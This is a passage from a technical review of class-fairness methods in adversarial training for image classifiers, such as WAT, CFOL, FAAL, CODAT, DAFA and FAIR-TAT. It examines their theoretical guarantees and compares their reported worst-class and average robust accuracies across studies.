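In real training, the extra weight should lower cat's loss and slow this drift. But WAT has no minimum weight, so it could in principle give the strong classes too little, much as GAIRAT did with robust images.

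CFOL needs no validation set. It keeps a score $s_y$ for each class and draws the class of each training image with probability

$$p_y = \frac{\gamma}{K} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If the model misclassifies the attacked image, CFOL adds $\eta/p_y$ to that class's score. Dividing by $p_y$ makes each error count for more in classes that CFOL draws rarely, which compensates for their fewer draws. (The printed algorithm subtracts this amount, which would favor the easiest classes, but the accompanying code adds it.) With $\gamma = 1/2$ and ten classes, CFOL draws each class with a probability between 5% and 55%. Unlike WAT, it therefore guarantees each class a minimum share of training.

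FAAL, the method from *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, computes new weights for every batch of training images. For each class it averages the margin $\max_{j\neq y} p_j - p_y$ over the attacked images, where the $p_j$ are the model's probabilities. It then solves

$$\max_w \sum_{c} w_c m_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(U, w) \le \tau,$$

where $m_c$ is the average margin for class $c$ and $U$ gives every class equal weight. The resulting weights multiply the usual cross-entropy loss. The paper uses $\tau = 0.5$ for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. If one class is far behind and the other nine are level, this limit allows the weak class roughly half the total weight and leaves each other class about 5%.

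FAAL almost always moves the class weights as far from equal as $\tau$ allows. The sum it maximizes is linear in the weights, so the maximum lies on the edge of the permitted region whenever the class margins differ. This happens even if the classes are equally robust and their margins differ only by chance. A batch of 128 images, a common size, contains about 13 images per class on CIFAR-10 and about one on CIFAR-100, so chance has a large effect on the margins. The paper's lower $\tau$ on CIFAR-100, 0.05, limits how far chance can move the weights.

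The extra computation is small. The FAAL paper gives 2.69 minutes per CIFAR-10 epoch for FAAL, 2.63 for TRADES and 2.88 for WAT.

### What the guarantees cover

All three methods come with theorems, but none of the theorems gives a useful figure for the networks in the experiments.

Let $m_k$ be the lowest validation loss that class $k$ reached after any epoch, and let $\bar L$ be the validation loss under WAT's weights, averaged over all $T$ epochs. Under some assumptions about the losses, Li and Liu prove that

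$$\max_k m_k \le \bar L + \frac{\ln(K+1)}{T\eta}.$$

Different classes may reach their lowest loss at different epochs. Suppose cat has a loss of 0.3 and dog has 0.9 at epoch 60, and the values are reversed at epoch 70. The left side can then be 0.3 even though each checkpoint has a class with a loss of 0.9. A user needs a single checkpoint that does well on all classes, and the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

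It also assumes losses between 0 and 1, while the TRADES loss has no upper limit. With 100 epochs and $\eta = 0.1$, the last term alone is 0.24, which is large for losses between 0 and 1.

The theorem for CFOL concerns $n$ models drawn at random from different moments in training. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their average error on the worst class of the training set is at most

$$\frac{6C}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{4K\ln(2K/\delta)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \text{smaller terms},$$

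where $T$ is the number of training steps and $C$ is a limit on the total number of errors during training, whatever order the classes come in. Errors never exceed 100%, so the bound is informative only if $C/T$ is below one sixth. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is far from that. If the model misclassifies half the attacked images during training, the first term is already 3, or 300%.

For one model, the term with $n$ is about 3.5 at 95% confidence, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,200 models. However, Pethick and colleagues find that one model is enough in practice. They acknowledge that their best $\eta$ is smaller than the theory suggests, probably because the assumption about $C$ fails for some orders of classes.

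FAAL's theorem states that, with probability at least $1-e^{-\tau n+O(n)}$ for $n$ training samples, the weighted training loss exceeds the ordinary loss on test data with an unknown mix of classes. The $O(n)$ term is unspecified and may grow as fast as $\tau n$ and cancel it, so the printed formula guarantees nothing. Even a corrected version would concern a loss averaged over classes. The theorem also fits the problem loosely, because an attack on CIFAR-10 changes the images but not the number in each class.

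The case for these methods therefore rests on their measured accuracy.

### WAT's gain over TRADES

Li and Liu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reported these robust accuracies (in percent):

| Attack | TRADES, average | WAT, average | TRADES, worst class | WAT, worst class | Worst-class gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 51.7 | 49.1 | 25.2 | 36.6 | +11.4 |
| CW | 50.4 | 47.6 | 24.1 | 33.3 | +9.2 |
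| AutoAttack | 48.6 | 46.0 | 21.7 | 30.1 | +8.4 |

The gain is three points smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD, but most of it remains. On a larger network, WRN-34-10, the gain was 11.6 points under PGD and 9.8 under AutoAttack, and the average fell by about two points under both attacks.

The setting of $\eta$ determines how much average robustness WAT gives up. Under AutoAttack, raising $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased worst-class robustness by 5.5 points and lowered average robustness by only 0.6. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 increased worst-class robustness by another 3.0 points but lowered the average by 3.1. The main results use $\eta = 0.1$.

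Four other groups have published comparisons of WAT with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) retrained WAT and CFOL using the methods' published code for *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*. The table gives worst-class accuracies in percent.

| Source | Network | Attack | TRADES | WAT | Gain | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 21.7 | 30.1 | +8.4 | −2.6 |
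| FAAL paper | ResNet-18 variant | AutoAttack | 20.7 | 30.7 | +10.0 | −2.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-18 | A3 | 21.3 | 28.6 | +7.2 | −3.5 |
| Zhi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 24.5 | 30.9 | +6.4 | −2.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 25.9 | 29.5 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Li and Liu | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 20.9 | 30.7 | +9.8 | −2.1 |
| Zhi and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 27.7 | 30.3 | +2.6 | −2.1 |

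As with CFA, the baseline's results vary more than the defense's. WAT's worst-class accuracy is between 28.6% and 30.9% in every row. TRADES ranges from 20.7% to 27.7%, and its two results on WRN-34-10 differ by nearly seven points. Estimates of WAT's gain therefore differ almost entirely because the worst-class accuracy reported for plain TRADES differs.

WAT scores higher than even the strongest TRADES baselines, so weak baselines don't fully explain its gain. But the two smallest gains, 2.6 and 3.6 points, are only about two to three times the usual sampling error. WAT should give a modest gain over a TRADES model as fair as these baselines.

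The reruns also show a larger gain for WAT over TRADES under PGD than under AutoAttack on ResNet-18. Zhi and colleagues measured 7.8 points under PGD and 6.4 under AutoAttack, and Zhao and colleagues measured 5.4 and 3.6. In each of the three studies that ran both attacks, the gain was about a fifth to a third smaller under AutoAttack. PGD inflates GAIRAT's gain far more, and WAT stays ahead of TRADES under both attacks.

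WAT's improvement for the weakest class is real, but the other classes do worse. The changes in the table imply that, with the small networks, the other nine lost at least three to five points each on average.

### WAT on other datasets

WAT's trade-off between worst-class and average robustness is worse on STL-10. Lee and colleagues measured worst-class robustness of 6.7% for WAT and 7.7% for TRADES, while Zhi and colleagues measured 11.6% for WAT and 9.0% for TRADES. With 800 test images per class, neither difference is clearly larger than the noise. WAT's average robustness, however, was clearly lower, by 4.4 points in one study and 5.0 in the other. Setting images aside to choose the weights probably hurts WAT more on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10, because STL-10 has a small training set.

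On CIFAR-100, the worst-class figures are too coarse to compare. WAT classified two more images correctly in its worst class than TRADES did in the FAAL paper, about half an image more on average in Lee and colleagues' results, and the same number in Zhi and colleagues' test.

WAT's average robustness on CIFAR-100 is measured on 10,000 images and should be steady, yet the studies disagree about it too:

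| Source | Attack | WAT, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A3 | 22.7 |
| FAAL paper | AutoAttack | 22.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | AutoAttack | 17.5 |
| Zhi and colleagues | AutoAttack | 26.0 |

The agreement between the first two rows may be weaker evidence than it seems. The FAAL paper's TRADES result on CIFAR-100 matches Li and Liu's to the last digit, so its WAT result may also come from their paper instead of a new run. The 26.0% is also doubtful because all four of WAT's average accuracies in that CIFAR-100 table, on clean images and under three attacks, are whole numbers, while none of the other methods' averages are. Someone probably rounded them or entered them by hand.

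Sampling noise can't explain the remaining five-point gap to 17.5%. One possible cause is $\eta$, which Li and Liu chose separately for each dataset from six values between 0.001 and 0.5. A value that works with ten classes may be too large for a hundred. Whatever the cause, a user can't assume that WAT's small loss in average robustness on CIFAR-10 carries over to other datasets.

WAT's gain on SVHN depends heavily on the baseline. In Zhi and colleagues' results under AutoAttack, WAT's worst-class robust accuracy is 3.8 points higher than that of TRADES, but its average is 3.5 points lower. Compared with PGD-AT, WAT gains only 1.3 points in the worst class, and the average is nearly the same.

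### CFOL and its baseline

Pethick and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 PGD steps of size 1/255. They report that, compared with PGD-AT, CFOL raised worst-class accuracy from 23.5% to 32.0% and lowered average accuracy from 51.4% to 50.1%. Across three random seeds, worst-class accuracy averaged 20.7% for PGD-AT, with a spread of 2.5 points, and 30.8% for CFOL, with a spread of 5.2 points. The gain is clearly positive, but its size is uncertain because results varied between seeds.

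More than half of the 8.5-point gain depends on checkpoint selection. The main results use the checkpoint with the best average robustness on validation images. Selecting by worst-class robustness instead raises PGD-AT to 28.6% and CFOL to only 32.6%, which reduces the gain to 4.0 points, but it also lowers PGD-AT's average robustness by 2.3 points. A user who cares about the worst class could therefore get much of CFOL's benefit by saving a different checkpoint of a PGD-AT model.

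Under AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy fell to 12.6% for the PGD-AT model and 20.7% for a CFOL model. Average accuracy was two points lower with CFOL. This CFOL model's clean accuracies match those of a run with a larger $\eta$, which had a worst-class accuracy of 30.0% under PGD, so it is apparently not the model behind the 32% claim. Its worst-class gain over PGD-AT grew from 6.5 points under PGD to 8.1 under AutoAttack.

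Zhi and colleagues found the opposite pattern with ResNet-18 (worst-class accuracy in percent):

| Attack | PGD-AT | TRADES | CFOL | Gain over PGD-AT | Gain over TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 22.0 | 28.5 | 32.3 | +10.3 | +3.8 |
| CW | 22.4 | 25.9 | 25.6 | +3.2 | −0.3 |
| AutoAttack | 18.8 | 24.5 | 22.1 | +3.3 | −2.4 |

The PGD result matches the original claim almost exactly. However, CFOL's accuracy drops 6.7 points from PGD to CW while PGD-AT's doesn't drop, a warning sign also seen with GAIRAT. Under the stronger attacks, CFOL loses two thirds of its gain over PGD-AT and does worse than TRADES.

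The two studies report similar accuracy for CFOL under AutoAttack, 20.7% and 22.1%, but their PGD-AT baselines differ by 6.2 points. Pethick and colleagues' baseline has unusually low worst-class accuracy for a model with 46.4% average robustness, which suggests that the checkpoint came from an epoch when worst-class accuracy happened to be low. The smaller gain therefore better estimates what CFOL adds to a typical PGD-AT model.

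CFOL differs from TRADES in both its sampling and its loss, which is the PGD-AT loss, so comparing the two methods does not show the effect of sampling alone. CFOL's sampling rule could be combined with TRADES, and testing that combination against TRADES alone would isolate the effect.

CFOL does better under AutoAttack on the larger WRN-34-10, where its worst-class accuracy is 27.8%, 5.5 points above PGD-AT and level with TRADES. On SVHN, its worst-class accuracy is 4.4 points below PGD-AT's, and its average accuracy is ten points below.

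### FAAL: two epochs of fine-tuning

The FAAL paper takes four adversarially trained WRN-34-10 models and fine-tunes each for two epochs with the new class weights. One version of FAAL also uses adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which TRADES-AWP also uses. The gains below are in points of worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Starting model | AWP in fine-tuning | Gain under PGD | Gain under CW | Gain under AutoAttack | Change in average, AutoAttack |
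|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | No | +7.7 | +8.6 | +11.3 | −1.7 |
| PGD-AT | Yes | +9.3 | +9.8 | +12.5 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | No | +12.7 | +13.4 | +12.1 | −1.6 |
| TRADES | Yes | +16.2 | +13.8 | +12.2 | −0.1 |
| MART | No | +5.3 | +11.4 | +12.0 | −2.3 |
| MART | Yes | +7.0 | +12.0 | +14.4 | −0.6 |
| TRADES-AWP | No | +6.2 | +7.9 | +4.8 | −6.3 |
| TRADES-AWP | Yes | +14.6 | +13.6 | +11.2 | −2.3 |

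Fine-tuning raises the PGD-AT model's worst-class accuracy from 29.9% to 37.6% under PGD and from 24.4% to 35.7% under AutoAttack. The gain is larger under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, so it can't be the result of testing against a weak one.

With AWP, FAAL keeps average accuracy under AutoAttack at 52.5% and raises worst-class accuracy by 12.5 points. This is close to the ideal result for a fairness method, although the other nine classes must have lost an average of at least 1.4 points. FAAL's class weights alone lower the average by 1.7 points, so AWP makes up that loss.

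AWP is a general technique for improving average robustness, not fairness, and the PGD-AT baseline doesn't use it. The main comparison also has no model fine-tuned for the same two epochs with equal class weights. Worst-class accuracy fluctuates so much between epochs that a short run at a low learning rate can change it by several points. Fine-tuning with AWP and equal weights would show how much of the 12.5 points comes from FAAL, and would take only two epochs per model.

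Even when the fine-tuning includes AWP, the TRADES-AWP model's average falls from 56.2% to 53.9%. The four models that FAAL fine-tuned with AWP start between 22.0% and 25.8% in the worst class and finish close together, between 35.4% and 37.0%, with averages between 50.3% and 53.9%. The fine-tuning seems to bring every model to a similar balance between average and worst-class accuracy, so that a model with a higher starting average loses more of it.

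The paper also trains a smaller network from scratch with FAAL. Under AutoAttack, the version based on PGD-AT scores 33.7% in its worst class and 49.1% on average, compared with 12.9% and 47.4% for PGD-AT. The apparent worst-class gain of 20.8 points depends on a weak baseline, because other groups' small PGD-AT models mostly score between 17% and 20% in their worst class. FAAL also uses weight averaging here, and the baseline apparently does not. Against Wei and colleagues' PGD-AT model with weight averaging, which scored 21.3% and 49.6%, FAAL's worst-class gain would still be large, at about 12 points, with a slightly lower average.

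These from-scratch figures are the best results under AutoAttack, so they partly reflect luck. Choosing the best checkpoint matters less for fine-tuning, since two epochs leave few to choose from. It also gives FAAL no advantage over FRL, which had 80 epochs to choose from.

On CIFAR-100, FAAL raises worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2% after fine-tuning and to 3% when trained from scratch, and each percentage point represents one test image in that class.

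### CODAT: a formula for the weights

Zhi and colleagues tested WAT and CFOL as baselines for their own method, class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT). They discussed FAAL but didn't test it, so their results don't show whether its gains persist under strong attacks.

CODAT also keeps the weights near equal, but it measures the distance by $\sum_k (w_k - 1/K)^2/(1/K)$, the $\chi^2$ divergence, and limits it to $\eta$. With this measure, the inner maximization has a solution that needs no search:

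$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 + \sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k - \bar R}{\mathrm{SD}(R)}\Big)$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average of the class losses and $\mathrm{SD}(R)$ is their standard deviation. Substituting these weights shows that CODAT minimizes $\bar R + \sqrt{\eta}\,\mathrm{SD}(R)$, the average loss plus a penalty on the spread between classes. The penalty shrinks when weak classes improve but also when strong ones get worse, as the standard deviation does when used as a fairness score.

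The formula can also give a class negative weight, which pushes training to raise that class's loss. The derivation requires nonnegative weights, but the solution does not enforce this. With $\eta = 0.8$, the value used for WRN-34-10, any class whose loss is more than 1.12 standard deviations below the average gets a negative weight. For the attacked errors of the invented model G from earlier, the formula would give cat a weight of 26% and automobile −2%. With $\eta = 0.3$, the value used for ResNet-18, the weights would be 20% and 2.6%. In the paper's comparison with other fairness methods on ResNet-18, automobile is the class on which CODAT does worse.

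The following AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 put seven methods under the same conditions (accuracies in percent):

| Method | ResNet-18, average | ResNet-18, worst class | WRN-34-10, average | WRN-34-10, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 47.0 | 18.8 | 47.5 | 22.3 |
| TRADES | 49.5 | 24.5 | 52.2 | 27.7 |
| FRL | 46.1 | 26.4 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| BAT | 44.9 | 21.9 | 45.2 | 25.0 |
| CFOL | 43.0 | 22.1 | 48.2 | 27.8 |
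| WAT | 46.8 | 30.9 | 50.1 | 30.3 |
| CODAT | 46.6 | 32.3 | 50.2 | 33.4 |

CODAT raises worst-class accuracy over TRADES by 7.8 points on ResNet-18 and 5.7 on WRN-34-10, while average accuracy falls by 3.0 and 2.0 points. Its leads over WAT on the same networks are 1.4 and 3.1 points. Zhi and colleagues tried twenty values of $\eta$ and kept the one with the best accuracy under PGD and CW. If they used the test images for this, the selection alone could explain the 1.4-point lead, but the 3.1-point lead is harder to explain that way.

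CODAT's advantage is clearest on SVHN, where its worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack is 38.6%, 5.3 points above WAT's, although its average accuracy is 0.8 points lower. On STL-10, its worst-class lead over WAT is 1.6 points, or 13 test images. The paper also introduces the fairness elasticity coefficient, which shows a larger lead for CODAT, but this score equals $e^\rho$ and so ranks methods exactly as ρ does.

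The same tests cover the two earlier defenses in the table, BAT and FRL. BAT's worst class is less robust than that of TRADES, by 2.6 points on ResNet-18 and 2.7 on WRN-34-10. This is the third group to find a loss where BAT reported a gain. FRL gains 1.9 points on ResNet-18, close to the 2.2 that Zhao and colleagues measured, and nothing on WRN-34-10.

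## DAFA, FAIR-TAT and TRIX: training against confusion between similar classes

WAT, CFOL and FAAL weight each class by how badly the model does on it, regardless of which classes its images are mistaken for. But errors under attack are not evenly spread across classes. Lee and colleagues found that a TRADES model on CIFAR-10 mistakes attacked cats mostly for other animals, especially dogs, and much less often for vehicles. DAFA uses this pattern to shift training effort to a weak class from the classes it resembles. FAIR-TAT and TRIX instead change the training attack so that it pushes some images toward a chosen wrong class.

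DAFA has the best evidence of the three. In tests by three groups on CIFAR-10 with small networks, it raised worst-class robustness by 3 to 9 points over TRADES and lowered average robustness by less than one point.

### Similar classes make a class weak

Lee and colleagues trained two TRADES models on five classes each, using the same cat images in both. Cat was the weakest class when the others were bird, deer, dog and horse, but the strongest when they were airplane, automobile, ship and truck. They also trained two-class models that paired bird with deer, horse or truck. Accuracy on bird rose and the gap between the two classes shrank as the other class became less similar to bird.

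Earlier theories, including one by Xu and colleagues, explained weak classes by how much the images within them vary. In Lee and colleagues' TRADES models, robust accuracy was not clearly related to this variance, but it rose with a class's average distance from the other classes. They measured distance between class centers in the model's internal features, so the correlation is partly circular. A model that separates cats poorly will also place them close to other animals. The five-class experiment is stronger evidence because the cat images stay the same and only the other classes change.

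Lee and colleagues also prove the effect of distance in a toy problem. It has two classes with normally distributed data in $d$ dimensions. The harder class has a standard deviation $\sigma > 1$ and the easier one has a standard deviation of 1. The centers are at $\eta$ and $-\alpha\eta$ in every coordinate, so a larger $\alpha$ moves the classes apart. For the best linear classifier, the harder class has a robust error of

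$$\Phi\left(-Ag + \sqrt{\frac{A^2g^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{2\ln\sigma}{\sigma^2-1}}\right), \qquad A = \frac{2\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}{\sigma^2-1}, \quad g = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\eta - \epsilon,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attack appears only in $g$, which is half the distance between the centers minus $\epsilon$. Attacking the images therefore has the same effect as moving each class $\epsilon$ closer to the other.

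For example, let $d=4$, $\sigma=2$, $\eta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. At $\alpha=1$, where the classes are close together, an attack raises the gap in error between them from 7 points to 24. At $\alpha=3$, where they are farther apart, the same attack raises it from less than half a point to under 2 points.

### DAFA's weights

DAFA first trains a model with TRADES for 70 of 110 epochs. It then computes $p_i(j)$, the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ on attacked images of class $i$. For each pair of classes, DAFA treats the one with the lower $p_i(i)$ as harder and moves weight to it from the easier one. The final weight of class $i$ is

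$$W_i = 1 + \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{p_i(i)<p_j(j)\}\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j) - \mathbf{1}\{p_i(i)>p_j(j)\}\,p_j(i)\,p_i(i)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the changes. Suppose a model with three classes gives these average probabilities:

| Attacked images of | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Probability of truck |
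|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With $\lambda=1$, the transfers are:

- **Dog to cat:** $0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.30$
- **Truck to cat:** $0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.09$
- **Truck to dog:** $0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.09$

The final weights are 1.39 for cat, $1 - 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.79$ for dog and $1 - 0.09 - 0.09 = 0.82$ for truck. They still average one, because every transfer adds to one class what it takes from another. Dog has the lowest weight even though it is the second-weakest class. A method based only on accuracy would have taken more weight from truck.

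DAFA uses the weights in two places in the TRADES loss:

$$W_y\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le W_y\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

In the example, the training limit becomes 11.1/255 for cat, 6.3/255 for dog and 6.6/255 for truck. DAFA computes the weights only once, so it adds almost no training time. In extreme cases the formula can produce negative weights, which Lee and colleagues clip to keep them positive. On CIFAR-10 the weights stay around one, so DAFA avoids the near-zero weights that undermined GAIRAT.

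Like FRL, DAFA gives weak classes a larger limit, whereas CFA gives them a smaller one. Lee and colleagues justify their choice with another toy problem, in which two classes have equal spread. The attack moves each class's center toward the other by that class's limit, and the best boundary lies halfway between the moved centers. Giving one class a larger limit therefore moves the boundary away from that class by half the difference between the limits. For cat and dog in the example, the shift is 2.4/255.

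### Loss weights and margins

An ablation separates the two uses of the weights. These are Lee and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 under A3, with DAFA added to TRADES and to PGD-AT (accuracies in percent):

| Version | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst class | PGD-AT, average | PGD-AT, worst class | PGD-AT, worst class, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without DAFA | 49.8 | 21.3 | 48.7 | 18.3 | 64.6 |
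| Loss weights only | 49.4 | 28.1 | 48.5 | 25.5 | 69.1 |
| Margins only | 49.5 | 23.6 | 48.9 | 15.2 | 54.9 |
| Both | 49.1 | 30.5 | 48.0 | 21.8 | 67.4 |

With TRADES, the loss weights account for 6.8 of the 9.2 points gained. These weights apply only to clean images, but they also help under attack. The cross-entropy term moves the decision boundary away from cats, and the KL term keeps the model's predictions on attacked cats close to its predictions on clean ones.

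With PGD-AT, larger margins hurt the worst class, and the full method does 3.7 points worse than loss weights alone. Lee and colleagues suggest this happens because PGD-AT trains only on attacked images. If the attack moves cat images far from their original positions, training no longer protects the region around the clean images, and the model may assign that region to a third class. TRADES also trains on clean images, which should prevent this. The explanation fits the ten-point drop in worst-class clean accuracy and a test with only two classes, where larger margins helped even with PGD-AT.

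They checked this by adding adversarial vertex mixup (AVmixup), which trains on random points between each clean image and its attacked version. Larger margins then raised worst-class accuracy by about two points, to 16.4%. This is weak support because the spread was 1.2 points and AVmixup also lowered average robustness by seven points. The results also don't show which class the clean cat images were misclassified as.

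A simpler explanation may be that the model could not fit such strong attacks on weak classes. Larger training limits also hurt these classes around the best checkpoints in Wei and colleagues' PGD-AT models. Adding an ordinary clean-image loss to PGD-AT, with the margins unchanged, would better test Lee and colleagues' account. For now, a user of PGD-AT should apply DAFA's loss weights but not its margins.

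It is less clear how much of the gain depends on similarity between classes. Lee and colleagues also computed the weights from the similarity of the model's internal features, and worst-class accuracy was 29.6%, almost as high as before. They note that these similarities varied little between pairs of classes. So the weights must have depended mainly on the order of the classes by difficulty, as in older methods. A direct test would be to take the same total weight equally from all easier classes and compare the result with DAFA's.

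The method is not very sensitive to its other settings. Starting it anywhere between epoch 10 and epoch 90 gave a worst-class accuracy of 29.3% to 30.6%. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.5 increased worst-class robustness to 32.0% but lowered the average by 0.7 points and worst-class clean accuracy by 3.4 points. At $\lambda=2$, worst-class robustness fell to 29.3%, perhaps because a class with reduced weight became the new worst.

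### DAFA's gain under A3 and AutoAttack

Over 15 checkpoints, DAFA raised worst-class accuracy under A3 from 21.3% to 30.5% and lowered the average from 49.8% to 49.1%. If the same class was worst before and after, the other nine lost about 1.9 points each on average. The worst-class gain grew with $\beta$, from 4.6 points at $\beta=1$ to 6.3 at $\beta=3$ and 8.9 at $\beta=9$.

Two other groups have re-run DAFA, Zhao and colleagues and, with five training runs per method, Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *TRIX*. Medi and colleagues' tables name AutoAttack, but their text describes an adaptive version, apparently A3. The results on CIFAR-10 are (worst-class accuracies in percent):

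| Source | Network | Attack | TRADES | DAFA | Gain | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-18 | A3 | 21.3 | 30.5 | +9.2 | −0.8 |
| Medi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | A3 | 23.1 | 30.2 | +7.1 | −0.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 25.9 | 29.0 | +3.1 | −0.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | MobileNet-v2 | AutoAttack | 22.1 | 28.0 | +5.9 | −0.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | WRN28 | A3 | 26.2 | 34.2 | +8.0 | −1.0 |
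| Medi and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | A3 | 24.1 | 33.2 | +9.1 | +1.7 |

On ResNet-18, Lee and colleagues' gain from DAFA is 6.1 points larger than Zhao and colleagues'. The two papers' TRADES baselines differ by 4.6 points and their DAFA models by 1.5, so three quarters of the disagreement comes from the baseline. The baseline also accounted for most of the disagreement over CFA.

The higher average in the last row also reflects a weak baseline. Medi and colleagues' TRADES model on the large network averages only 50.1%, compared with 54.0% for Lee and colleagues' TRADES model on WRN28. Even Medi and colleagues' DAFA model, at 51.9%, is below that 54.0%.

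DAFA's gain over TRADES also depends on the attack. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, the gain was 5.2 points under PGD, 4.0 under CW and 3.1 under AutoAttack. As with CFA, this drop is only about twice its standard error. On MobileNet-v2, the gain shrank less, from 7.2 to 5.9 points.

DAFA also raised worst-class robustness on STL-10, by 2.3 to 3.0 points in Lee and colleagues' main setup and in the setups of three rival methods. Each gain is small for a class with 800 test images, but seeing one in all four setups makes chance a less likely explanation. Average robustness fell by 1.4 points in the main setup.

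DAFA's results on CIFAR-100 are mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' tests under AutoAttack, DAFA raised ResNet-18's average robustness by 0.8 points over the ten weakest classes and by 1.7 points over all classes. On MobileNet-v2, it lowered the same averages by 0.9 and 2.6 points.

### A penalty on the confusion matrix

*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) treats confusion as something to reduce directly. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of class $i$'s attacked images that the model puts in class $j$, with zeros on the diagonal. Each row then adds up to the robust error of one class. The method penalizes the spectral norm $\|C\|_2$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For $K$ classes,

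$$\max_i \sum_j C_{ij} \le \sqrt{K}\,\|C\|_2,$$

so a small enough norm guarantees a low worst-class error.

The penalty can also fall without accuracy improving. Suppose the model misclassifies 70% of attacked cats and makes no other errors. If it labels all of those misclassified cats as dogs, the norm is 0.70. If it spreads them evenly over the nine other classes, the norm is 0.23, although accuracy on cats is the same. The measured gains also depend on the baseline. The paper's TRADES model scores about five points lower on its worst class under AutoAttack than Zhao and colleagues' TRADES model.

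### FAIR-TAT: attacks with a chosen target

Ordinary adversarial training uses untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong class. Weak classes lie close together, so these attacks mostly push their images toward one another. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024; published at WACV 2025) instead chooses a target class for each training image and runs PGD with the step reversed, to lower the cross-entropy for that class. (The printed update adds the step, which would push the image away from the target, but the paper's algorithm correctly minimizes the loss for the target.) The model then learns to give the attacked image its original label.

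FAIR-TAT chooses each target class with probability proportional to its false positives, which are images of other classes that the model mistakes for that class. If 250 of 1,000 errors are images mistaken for cats, cat has a 25% chance of being the target, before excluding each image's own class. Several robust models from RobustBench had many false positives for cat and for airplane, which is a fairly strong class.

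This rule does not address worst-class accuracy directly. Training the model on dog images attacked toward the cat class reduces the number of dogs mistaken for cats. But robust accuracy on cats depends on how many cats the model misclassifies, and moving the decision boundary toward cats could increase that number. FAIR-TAT's effect on cats depends on the balance of these changes.

FAIR-TAT also uses CFA's rule for setting perturbation limits in training, which gives weak classes smaller limits. Targeted attacks succeed less often than untargeted ones, so training accuracy is higher and the limits are larger than CFA's.

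In supplementary results, Medi, Jung and Keuper added FAIR-TAT to several methods on CIFAR-10. They used PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, and five random seeds. FAT is friendly adversarial training, and "+ CFA" means the model also used CFA's weight averaging. Accuracies are in percent and changes are in percentage points.

| Added to | Worst class under AutoAttack, before | After | Gain, PGD | Gain, AutoAttack | Gain, Square | Change in average, AutoAttack |
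|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 15.4 | 18.7 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +7.3 | −0.7 |
| PGD-AT + CFA | 19.3 | 24.8 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +11.4 | −0.4 |
| TRADES | 18.7 | 20.8 | −0.4 | +2.1 | +3.7 | −1.2 |
| TRADES + CFA | 21.3 | 24.0 | +1.7 | +2.7 | +3.2 | −0.5 |
| FAT | 16.0 | 17.9 | +4.0 | +1.9 | +5.5 | +0.4 |
| FAT + CFA | 22.6 | 22.1 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −5.1 |

Under AutoAttack, FAIR-TAT gained 1.9 to 5.5 points in five of the six cases. The largest gain is slightly doubtful because the method scored 24.8% under AutoAttack, higher than its 24.6% under PGD. The baselines are low because the paper reports the last checkpoint of each run. Wei and colleagues' TRADES models did about as poorly at their last checkpoints. FAIR-TAT with TRADES and CFA reached 24.0%, which is still below Zhao and colleagues' plain TRADES model.

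The supplement also includes an ablation of the rule for choosing targets, measured under PGD. With class-specific limits, worst-class accuracy was 19.7% for targets based on false positives and 18.4% for random targets. With equal limits, it was 17.7% for targets based on false positives and 19.0% for random targets. The spreads were between 0.9 and 2.7 points, so these results do not show that the rule helps.

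With equal limits, both types of targeted training raised average clean accuracy from 84.0% to 87.3% but lowered average robustness by about two points. This resembles BAT's trade-off and is what one would expect from a weaker training attack. Class-specific limits recovered most of the lost robustness.

On CIFAR-100, FAIR-TAT raised TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack from 1.7% to 4.8% on the weakest tenth of the classes and from 25.9% to 26.7% on average. The gain on the weakest classes is several times the sampling error, but Medi and colleagues don't report how much it varies across seeds.

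### TRIX: targeted attacks for strong classes only

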